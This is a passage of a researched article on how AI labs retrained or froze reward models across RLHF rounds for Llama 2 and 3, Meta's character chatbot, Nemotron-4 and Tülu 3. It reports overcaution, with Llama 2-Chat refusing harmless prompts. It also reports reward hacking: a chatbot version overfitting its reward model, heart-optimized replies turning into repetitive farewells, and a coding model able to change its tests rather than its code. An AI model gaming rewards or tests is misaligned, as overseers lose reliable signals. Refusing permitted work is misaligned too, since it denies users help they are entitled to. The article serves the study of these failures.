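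Only the differences between an ordinary reward model's scores are meaningful, so a fixed threshold would make little sense. Meta trained its safety model with an additional loss to classify each answer as safe or unsafe, which presumably gave the scores a fixed scale. With a cut-off of 0.5, the additional loss raised the share of unsafe answers the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

The final reward was

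R = whiten( logit(R_c) ) − β · KL

The logit turns a score between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded number, and whitening rescales the results to a standard average and spread. The last term is the usual KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, so they used it as well as updating the reward models with new comparisons, which arrived every week.

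### What went wrong in V3

Meta trained each early version only on answers from the version immediately before it, so V3 learned from answers written by V2. The policies kept improving overall, but some abilities got worse. V3, for example, had more trouble than earlier versions writing poems that rhymed, which the team noticed by reading the model's output.

For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, including those used for V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues say this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures for the decline or the recovery.

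The Llama 2 paper compares V3's regression to forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new data. Meta's procedure would have encouraged this, because each version started again from the base model, and any skill poorly represented among V2's selected answers had little chance of reaching V3. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, written within days of the release, Lambert instead called the regression a form of overfitting to the reward model.

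Meta's fix fits forgetting somewhat better than it fits Lambert's explanation. Meta changed the answers that the policy was trained on, but still used the reward model to select them. If the reward model had been giving bad rhymes high scores, it's not obvious why more high-scoring answers would help. Lambert's explanation remains possible, though, because earlier policies had been through less selection and their best answers may have had fewer of the features that the reward model overrated. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right without scores for the poems from V2 and V3.

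On either explanation, collecting new comparisons did not prevent the regression, and the overall improvement hid it. The average reward over thousands of prompts can rise while a skill that appears in only a few of them gets worse.

### Progress against ChatGPT

Meta chose among candidate models within each round by first looking at their scores from its latest reward models, which was cheap and quick. It then tracked the versions by comparing their answers with ChatGPT's on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. After V3, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both safety and helpfulness, as scored by Meta's reward models.

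Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that these reward models might favour Llama 2-Chat, since the same kind had been used to train it, and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, as they had expected, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. The smaller lead could mean that the policy had exploited the reward model, or that GPT-4 judged responses differently from Meta's annotators.

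The results were even closer when humans judged the answers. Three people rated each pair of answers to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate was about 53% if ties are left out, as Meta did in another of its GPT-4 comparisons. GPT-4 judged answers to different prompts, so the gap between 53% and more than 60% does not measure its bias. The result also depended on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). When Meta removed it from ChatGPT but not from its own model, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%.

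These human results describe the finished model. Touvron and colleagues publish no equivalent series for V1 to V5, although they collected data for one. At each round, annotators compared the new version's answers with the previous version's to check for regressions. Scialom told Latent Space that this automatically gave the team a win rate every time it uploaded a new model. Those win rates would have shown how much people thought each round improved the model, for comparison with the gain in reward.

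Red-teaming provides the closest thing to a published human measurement over time. Experts trying to provoke unsafe responses from the 7-billion-parameter model found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour at first and 0.45 after several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta also trained its models on what the testers found, so some of the improvement comes from fixing known weaknesses.

### Testing the claim of no divergence

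Touvron and colleagues knew that their reward scores might diverge from human preferences, and they cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They ran two checks for this divergence.

In one test, three annotators rated individual answers on a seven-point scale. Average reward rose with the human rating for both helpfulness and safety, and the team concluded that its reward models were well calibrated overall. To detect overoptimization, however, the team would have needed to compare answers from different stages of training. If a late policy's answers scored higher than an early policy's but received the same human ratings, the reward model would be overrating the late policy.

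In the other check, Meta looked at whether its own reward models' scores were diverging from those of a more general reward model trained on a range of public datasets. Touvron and colleagues write that they "have not yet observed any such divergence" and hypothesise that "iterative model updates may be helping to prevent this".

This check resembles Anthropic's split-data test, with the advantage that the general reward model was less likely to reflect the particular preferences of Meta's annotators. The public datasets it was trained on came largely from other annotators judging other models. But Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public comparisons, so any flaw from that shared data could have raised both scores together.

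The general reward model may also have been inaccurate on these answers. Touvron and colleagues do not report its accuracy, but they tested two public reward models on their helpfulness comparisons. The Open Assistant model was right 53.8% of the time and SteamSHP-XL 52.8%. If the general reward model was similarly poor at telling Llama 2-Chat's answers apart, it could easily have missed a modest divergence. Averaging over many prompts would have helped, but they publish neither the scores nor the number of prompts.

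Even if there was no divergence, the updates may not be the reason. Meta used rejection sampling alone for most of the versions and restarted each one from the base model. When it used PPO, it added a KL penalty and stopped early. Any of these could have kept the policy from straying far enough to exploit the reward model. Like Anthropic, Meta reports no comparison run with frozen reward models. The phrase "iterative model updates" could also refer to the new policies, the retrained reward models or both. As its wording suggests, the remark is best read as a guess about why divergence had not appeared.

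### Refusals after the release

Users soon found that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, a problem that the reward scores had not shown. In Interconnects, Lambert saw this as a possible sign of too much RLHF. He argued that reward models with only 65% to 75% accuracy will always overvalue some behaviour, and that a policy trained against them for long enough will overdo that behaviour.

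Meta's own experiment points to a more specific cause, the amount of safety data. The team trained six variants of the model with the same helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of the available safety data. As the share of safety data rose, the reward models' average safety score improved and their average helpfulness score stayed the same. These scores did not reveal an increase in wrongful refusals, which the team detected with a separate classifier. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, the rate was much higher and rose with the amount of safety data, reaching 27% by Lambert's reading.

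The variants differed in their data, not in how long they trained, so the extra refusals are not straightforward evidence of overoptimization. But the design of the reward may have contributed during PPO. On prompts with a safety tag, the reward came only from the safety model. That model scored the preferred answer higher 94.3% of the time when only that answer was safe, but only 56.9% of the time when both answers were safe. Its scores may therefore have done little to favor a careful, useful reply over a flat refusal.

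Some of the trouble also came from the system prompt rather than the training. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom said that excessive caution was one of the two main complaints after the release, and that the model did better without its system prompt. He preferred to err on the side of caution in a first open release of this scale and relax the restrictions later.

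In the same interview, he confirmed that Meta had held back a 34-billion-parameter version largely because of a poor safety result. The team had not had time to find out whether the problem was in the fine-tuning or in the evaluation.

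## What changed in Llama 3's six rounds, and what has Meta reported since?

For Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, Meta ran six rounds of post-training (everything that happens after pretraining). It kept retraining the reward model on new comparisons, as it had for Llama 2, but it gave up reinforcement learning and used the reward model to choose training data instead of training the policy directly against its scores. Meta has since returned to reinforcement learning. In later work on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, it measured how well an old reward model judges newer answers, which the Llama 2 paper did not report. It also described a case in which a policy overfit to its reward model even though Meta kept retraining the reward model.

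### One round, step by step

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes the procedure for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Each round went as follows:

1. Meta deployed several models, trained on different data or with different recipes. Annotators talked to them and, at each turn, compared answers from two of the models, rating the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve the winning answer, by editing it or by telling the model what to change.
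2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out those in which the preference was only slight or marginal.
3. The best available policy, usually from the previous round, wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the picked answers, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated material.
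5. It then trained the result with DPO, mostly on the latest batches of comparisons.

Meta fully refreshed the reward model between rounds, training it on both old and new comparisons. DPO used mainly the newest comparisons, which Meta says better match the answers of the policy being trained. Without the old comparisons, the reward model might start rewarding a habit that people had already rejected.

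Leaving out near ties made sense after Llama 2, whose reward models had done little better than chance on them. But the 10 to 30 answers in step 3 came from a single policy, and many must have been close in quality. The reward model therefore had to choose between similar answers after training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

Meta changed more than the reward model between rounds. It made the annotators' prompts harder as the models improved and adjusted the mix of fine-tuning data every round. In later rounds, it added system prompts to steer the tone and format of the sampled answers. For multilingual prompts, it sampled answers at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and at 0.6 in the last. Any gain from one round to the next would reflect the combined effect of these changes and the new reward model.

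### Selection instead of reinforcement learning

For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β · log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) )

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer and π₀ the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the one DPO started from. This is the usual reward model loss with β · log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Meta set β to 0.1. To predict that people will choose one answer 73% of the time, which takes a gap of one point, the policy must make that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other than it was at the start. That is less drastic than it sounds, because the probability of an answer is a product over hundreds of tokens.

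In Llama 3's rounds, the reward model influenced the policy only by selecting data from answers that an existing policy had already written. It could favour a flaw already present in those answers, but it could not lead the policy step by step to an exploit that no earlier policy had used. Under PPO, by contrast, a policy can gradually learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

This limits exploitation of the reward model but doesn't rule it out. Each round started from the pretrained model but trained on answers from the previous round's policy, which had itself been trained on selected answers. A habit that the reward model scored highly could therefore carry over and grow. DPO has a different weakness, because it learns directly from the annotators' choices, including any biases they share.

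Meta tried PPO but said it chose DPO because DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check (such as "write in more than 400 words"). Meta also considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. It didn't cite exploitation of the reward model as a reason, and it published no figures from the comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether exploitation explains PPO's worse results.

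### Emojis, apologies and self-generated code

In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation points in its training data, and an overly apologetic tone. It wrote rules to remove or change such examples, and limited the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". These habits could have come from the reward model's selections, the annotators' tastes or the models that wrote the answers. If annotators disliked the habits, retraining the reward model should eventually have removed them, but Meta evidently did not want to rely on that.

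Meta also used the reward model to filter the fine-tuning data, along with ratings from Llama 3, which it prompted to score each example. It kept every example that had a reward in the top quarter or full marks from Llama 3, because accepting either score found the most good examples on an internal test set. This meant that an answer the reward model wrongly scored in the top quarter stayed in, even if Llama 3 rated it poorly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "high disagreement rates" between the two scores, but doesn't give the rates or establish which score was more often right.

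Meta ran into a different problem when it tried to improve the models' programming with synthetic data. The two smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved significantly when trained on a larger model's output. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. So Meta had the model solve programming problems, ran the solutions through automatic checks and tests, and returned any errors to the model for correction. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after correction. The process produced about a million dialogues, and only those that passed every check went into training.

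A model learns little from another round of its own output unless something outside the model judges that output. In this episode, the outside check was running the code. It was imperfect because the model also wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change the test instead of the code. The episode involved no reward model refresh, but the same principle applies to one, where people judge the output.

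### What Meta published about the rounds

Meta describes its preference data by type:

| Type of comparison | Share of all comparisons | Average turns per dialogue | Average tokens per prompt | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 36.4 | 271.2 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 113.8 | 462.9 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 77.1 | 420.9 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 46.6 | 129.9 |
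| All | 100% | 3.8 | 44.5 | 284.0 |

The table does not give the number of comparisons, in total or by round. For Llama 2, Meta published both the total of 1.4 million and the size of every weekly batch. Without these counts for Llama 3, readers can't work out how much of each reward model's training data was new.

The post-training section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no results by round and no accuracy figures for the reward model. The sections on benchmarks, human evaluation and safety compare the finished models with competitors. The paper makes a few remarks about earlier stages. Red-teamers found that some attacks involving tools worked on many early checkpoints. In experiments with images, Meta updated the pool of models shown to annotators every week, and human evaluators preferred the DPO model to its supervised starting point in every iteration. The paper gives no numbers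 for this preference, which is between two stages of the same round, not between one round and the next.

Meta plotted reward scores for 100,000 answers, but only to check that running the model with less precise numbers had not damaged it. It trusted the scores more than standard benchmarks for this check, because the benchmarks had missed occasional corrupted answers. A similar plot for the six rounds would have shown how far the reward rose.

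### Llama 4 and the return to reinforcement learning

Meta had changed its approach by April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the next Llama models, describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from answers it generates during training, and then light DPO. Meta had found that too much fine-tuning and DPO before reinforcement learning restricted the policy's exploration and lowered its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore discarded more than half of its fine-tuning data as too easy, and 95% for the largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth.

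The announcement also mentions a "continuous online RL strategy", in which Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. This updated the prompts, but Meta does not mention a reward model or say whether it retrained one. A program can often check answers in mathematics and coding, so a learned reward model may have played little part in those areas. Meta's *Llama 4* page now also lists newer models, called Muse.

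### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta has published much more about a set of models that play user-created characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, released between March 2024 and March 2025. The goal was to increase engagement rather than to improve answers in general. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and after the public launch in July 2024, Meta judged each version by how much people used it.

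The cycle resembles Llama 3's until the last stage. Meta deployed a version, collected conversations, had annotators compare answers, retrained the reward models and used them to select fine-tuning data. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and applied a small amount of DPO. The last stage was online reinforcement learning against the reward model, so the policy had an opportunity to exploit the reward model, which Llama 3's policy did not. Meta first used an online form of DPO for this stage and later GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

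Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models, whose newest training data dates from 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so Meta was retraining roughly every four to six weeks. Meta trained each one on all the data up to its date. The researchers measured all four on each batch of comparisons, including batches that the older models had not been trained on. The comparisons were either static, where annotators judged the last answer in an existing conversation, or interactive, where they chatted with the character themselves.

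| New batch | Static: previous reward model | Static: retrained | Interactive: previous reward model | Interactive: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Meta could have run this test on Llama 2's weekly batches but did not report doing so. A reward model only about a month old scored close to chance on new interactive comparisons, and retraining raised its accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. More data alone does not explain the gain, because the three rounds of additional data raised static accuracy on the old September batch only from 72.5% to 74.2%.

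It is less clear that the policy's changing answers caused the drop. If they had, the reward model should have done worse the further it fell behind the policy. Instead, the September model lost about 15 points at once and then stayed level, scoring 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches. That looks more like a difference between any two batches than a gradual drift. The users' conversations, the annotators' questions and the product's features all changed over these months, and Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

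The gains are also surprisingly large compared with those in another experiment in the same paper. On a set of comparisons from user conversations, training raised agreement with a single annotator from 59.1% to 61.5% at best. On pairs where three annotators agreed, it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 72.9% at best. The researchers attribute the first result to noisy labels. If individual choices are that noisy, a 15-point gain on a new batch needs explaining. The test pairs may have overlapped with the training data. The researchers kept conversations for offline evaluation separate from those for training, but they do not describe the split for this test.

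### Predictions, people and live users

Before the launch, Meta had people compare each version with the previous one, and Nie and colleagues report the results alongside the reward model's predictions. From V2 to V7, people preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Its predictions were too high for all six versions, by between 2 and 7 points.

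Some of that gap would appear even with an unbiased reward model. People choose inconsistently between similar answers, which pulls human-judged win rates towards 50%, whereas a reward model always scores the same pair the same way. The gap was largest for V4 and had fallen to 4 points by V7. The chatbot did improve over the same period, as its human-judged win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 46.2%.

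After the launch, Meta replaced these human comparisons with live tests. It randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the current one, and compared the two groups over a week. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the chatbot, and engagement depth measures how much its users used it. The win rates in the table compare the new version with the previous one, as scored by the reward model.

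| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
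| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both breadth and depth, according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although the researchers write that seven did. V8 lost slightly on breadth, and V12 lost on depth. For four of the six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both gains were larger than the statistical uncertainty.

These gains do not measure the effect of retraining the reward model, because Meta ran no version with a frozen reward model for comparison. V9 introduced image generation, which by itself added 1.7% to breadth, as much as the whole version gained. The researchers call another image feature the main source of V10's gain. In a separate test, switching from online DPO to GRPO added 1.5% to breadth.

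In one live experiment, Meta isolated the effect of fresh prompts, though not of fresh judgements. It trained the same checkpoint twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest model and once on prompts from conversations with older versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This makes it more plausible that newer prompts also explain part of the advantage in Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets, where both the prompts and the comparisons changed.

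### How V12 went wrong

V12 had the highest reward model win rate on user conversations of any version, and it was the only one whose users engaged significantly less. Nie and colleagues call this overfitting to the reward model during reinforcement learning. They argue that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. V12's low win rate on internal conversations supports this explanation, since a version that was better overall should not have lost there.

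The problem occurred even though Meta had recently retrained the reward model. Meta released V12 on 25 November, a week after the date of the newest data in the November reward model. The other three reward models are also dated exactly seven days before a release, so V12 probably trained against the November one, though Meta does not confirm this. If V12 used the October reward model instead, that model was still less than six weeks old.

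Meta then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to this limit and did well, but V14's win rate on user conversations was 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. V12 differs from both in having a 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for V14 and 3 for V11. A large gap between the two win rates therefore looks like a better warning sign than a high win rate, but neither rule has much support because there was only one failure.

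The paper also links V12's failure to heavy emoji use, which Meta corrected by changing its annotation guidelines and data. The evidence conflicts, however, because an appendix reports emojis in fewer of V12's answers (16.7%) than V10's (20.2%). In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, and the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the reward model gave higher scores to a cheerful tone, which tends to come with emojis. If the policy was copying earlier turns, retraining the reward model would not help, and Meta now cleans up the prompts as well.

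### When users supply the reward

After V12, Meta also stopped using predictions of users' reactions as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only to help select fine-tuning data, as in Llama 3. Nie and colleagues had found, for example, that people often give a thumbs-up when the chatbot says thank you or good night at the end of a conversation, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to reward pleasantries.

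Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), had trained a policy against such a signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Their reward model predicted whether users of the Meta AI assistant would react to an answer with a heart, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But none of those models had been trained against it, so the correlation could not show how well the score would predict hearts once a model was trained to raise it.

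The researchers then trained three policies, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each policy, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and Han and colleagues warn that optimizing too hard for hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

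Retraining this reward model on the new conversations could make the problem worse, because it would probably link saying goodbye with hearts even more strongly. The model correctly predicted that users would send more hearts, but the mistake was treating hearts as a measure of a good answer.

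## Do the open Nemotron and Tülu reports refresh the reward model at all?

NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab, publish more about how they train language models than Anthropic or Meta does. They release model weights, training data and code, and in several cases the reward model too. The reports on their main 2024 releases, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Ai2's Tülu 3, describe post-training in several stages or iterations, but neither describes retraining a reward model between rounds, which Anthropic and Meta did. Instead, the two developers updated the model that wrote the training data, the answers being compared, or the starting point of the next training run. Both have since moved much of their reinforcement learning to rewards that a program can check.

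### New generators, one reward model

NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align Nemotron-4 340B, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Half went into supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA used the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, to train the reward model and for preference tuning. Meta had collected about 140 times as many comparisons for Llama 2 as there are examples in HelpSteer2. Models generated more than 98% of Nemotron's fine-tuning data.

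Unlike Anthropic's and Meta's reward models, which learned to pick the better of two answers, NVIDIA's rates a single answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA replaced the last layer of its base model with one that predicts these five ratings, and a weighted sum of them gives the reward. NVIDIA found that this separated real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length, presumably because verbosity has its own rating. At its release, the model had the highest accuracy (92.0%) on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer. RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so this result does not show how well the model scored Nemotron's own answers late in training.

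What changed from one iteration to the next was mainly the generator, the model that wrote the synthetic dialogues and answers. NVIDIA aligned its models while pretraining was still under way, in a procedure it calls "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment":

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, generated the first set of data.
2. NVIDIA used the data to align an early checkpoint of its own base model. The result was better than Mixtral.
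3. That aligned model generated a second, better set of data.
4. NVIDIA used the second set to align a later and stronger checkpoint.

NVIDIA says the student overtook its teacher because it started from a better base model and had better data, but it publishes no figures that separate the two effects. For the comparisons, NVIDIA sampled answers from several intermediate models at random. It made harder pairs by sampling repeatedly from whichever model did best on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers in short conversations. The answers therefore came from fairly recent policies, as they did at Anthropic and Meta, but no people judged them.

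NVIDIA changed the labeller once. For mathematics problems and checkable instructions, it used known answers or a program to decide which response was right. For everything else, it began with a language model as judge. It showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and kept the pair only if the judge chose the same response both times. It later replaced the judge with the reward model. On RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, while guessing would score 50%.

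This switch replaced the source of the reward and may well have improved the data a good deal. It was not a refresh, because nobody judged a newer policy's answers and used those judgments to retrain the reward model. The new labeller also had an unusually large influence, since it filtered the dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, ranked most of the preference pairs and selected the pairs for DPO. A flaw in it could therefore affect the policy through any of these steps.

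### Three rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization

After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA ran one stage of DPO on 160,000 examples. It found that the probability of the policy generating the preferred answers fell along with that of the rejected ones, even when the preferred answers were good. It also found that long training raised some benchmark scores while lowering others. NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the preferred answers to keep the policy from shifting too far, partly because the policy had not generated the answers it was trained on.

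It then introduced its own method, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). DPO uses only which of two answers is better, so it keeps pushing them apart even if the rejected one is nearly as good, and the policy unlearns good answers as a result. RPO also uses the size of the difference. It trains the policy until the gap between the answers, measured by how much the policy has changed their probabilities, matches the gap between their reward scores.

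In symbols, for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt,

a = β · log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − β · log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) )

b = η · ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

loss = σ(b) · log( σ(b)/σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) · log( (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)) )

Here π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward model's score and η is a scale factor, which NVIDIA set to 1. The loss is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart in either direction. Suppose the reward model scores one answer a point higher than the other. If the policy's gap widens from 1 to 3, the DPO loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, so DPO favors the wider gap. The RPO loss rises from 0 to 0.27, so RPO pushes the gap back toward 1.

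RPO therefore protects against overfitting to a ranking, but it makes the policy depend more on the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates an answer by two points, the policy learns to reproduce that error.

NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on a dataset of 300,000 examples, filtered less strictly than the DPO data. Each round started from the previous round's checkpoint and used it as the new reference model.

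| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, by prompt) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

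Most of the gain came in the first round, including 16.5 of the 18.2 points on IFEval and nearly all of the net gain on MT-Bench. That round also introduced a new loss function and nearly twice as much data, so its gains are weak evidence for the value of repetition. The second and third rounds are a cleaner test, and they added much less. In the last round, MT-Bench fell slightly and IFEval did not change. HumanEval fell and then rose, but it has only 164 problems, so a change of 2.4 points amounts to four problems.

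The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* does not mention retraining the reward model between these rounds or say whether NVIDIA sampled new answers for each one. It refers to a single dataset, which suggests that the answers and their scores stayed the same.

If they did, the loss itself shows what repetition would do. A round that reached its target exactly, with a equal to b, would satisfy

log( π₁(y⁺)/π₁(y⁻) ) = log( π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) ) + (η/β) · ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

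The next round takes π₁ as its reference and adds the last term again. After three rounds the policy has moved three times as far, the same distance as one round with a third of the β. For example, with β at 1, the top of the range NVIDIA searched, and a score gap of one point, one round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.7, and three rounds multiply them by 20. Real training stops short of the target, but three rounds against unchanged scores still optimize harder against the same reward model. That gives the model's errors more influence, while a refresh is meant to reduce it.

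There is no sign that this did Nemotron much harm. Scores on GSM8K and IFEval, where programs check the answers, held or rose in every round. But NVIDIA doesn't report reward scores or human preferences by round, and the small drop on MT-Bench could be noise or the start of overoptimization.

### Tülu 3: fresh answers for a fixed judge

Ai2 published Tülu 3 later in 2024 as a complete open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. *Tülu 3*, by Lambert (who writes Interconnects), Morrison and colleagues (2024), describes three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning, one pass of DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The team did not repeat the cycle.

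Models wrote and rated all the answers in the DPO data. For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and collected an answer from each. For some prompts, one answer came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. This produced 354,192 pairs, of which the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. The team labeled only one set of pairs "on-policy" in its inventory. That set has 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the smaller model's data.

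Lambert and colleagues tested whether including the policy's own answers in the preference data helps. They built three datasets from the same prompts. The first used only other models' answers, the second took one answer in each pair from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, and the third mixed the two. After DPO, the models trained with some of Tülu's own answers had higher average benchmark scores than the model trained without them. The report gives this result in a chart, with no figures in the text.

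GPT-4o supplied the labels in every case, so the experiment separates the effect of the answers from that of the judge, which Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets did not. The result suggests that fresh answers are useful even if nobody updates the judge. The test was mild, though, because the Tülu model that wrote the answers had not yet trained on any preferences and so had had no chance to learn a judge's weaknesses.

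Changing the judge made little difference. The team had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and answers and trained a policy on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Replacing both the answers and the labels made a larger difference. The team took the prompts from HelpSteer2 and two other public datasets, generated new answers, and had GPT-4o rate them. Models trained on the new data beat those trained on the originals. For HelpSteer2, this meant replacing human judgements with GPT-4o's. The new answers also came from stronger models, so the result does not show that GPT-4o was the better judge.

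### A reward model trained "only once"

Ai2 did train reward models for Tülu 3, and its experiments with them come closest to the kind of RLHF that Anthropic ran. In the main experiment, the team trained a reward model on a DPO dataset and then ran PPO against it on the same prompts, for 300,000 answers per run. Lambert and colleagues write that they trained the reward model "only once" and did not try to improve it. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's, and PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

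In an earlier comparison, PPO did worse. The starting model averaged 55.7 across the benchmarks, and two PPO runs ended at 55.5 and 54.5. The run with the weaker KL penalty had the lower score. A version of DPO that corrects for answer length reached 57.3. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, but ordinary DPO also ended below the starting model, at 55.2, and two PPO runs are too few to establish a trend.

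Thus none of the three labs published a comparison of frozen and refreshed reward models. Ai2 reported only a frozen-reward run, and Anthropic and Meta reported only refreshed ones. Ai2's choice was partly due to cost. Lambert and colleagues explain that repeating reward model training and PPO is more expensive than repeating DPO, and that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the policy it will produce.

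In one experiment with online DPO, the Tülu team updated a reward model with data that included its own policy's answers. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers, a reward model ranks them, and the policy immediately trains on the ranking. The team first trained a reward model on about 82,000 public comparisons. To improve mathematical performance, it then trained that reward model further on mathematical comparisons that included Tülu's answers, and ran online DPO for 200,000 answers. Scores on GSM8K improved little or not at all, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell.

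That is slight evidence that a refresh helps little, at least in mathematics. But the update happened only once, before the run started, so it left out any answers the policy wrote later. The team also did not pursue the method for long. It dropped repeated rejection sampling as well, because the gains were minimal for the computing power required. It remarked that publicly available models can struggle to pick the best of several answers, which would limit the benefit of generating more rounds of data.

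### Replacing the reward model with a program

In the final stage, the team replaced the reward model with a program, a method it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

and PPO maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty. The training set had 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems with known answers. The rest were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as a required number of paragraphs.

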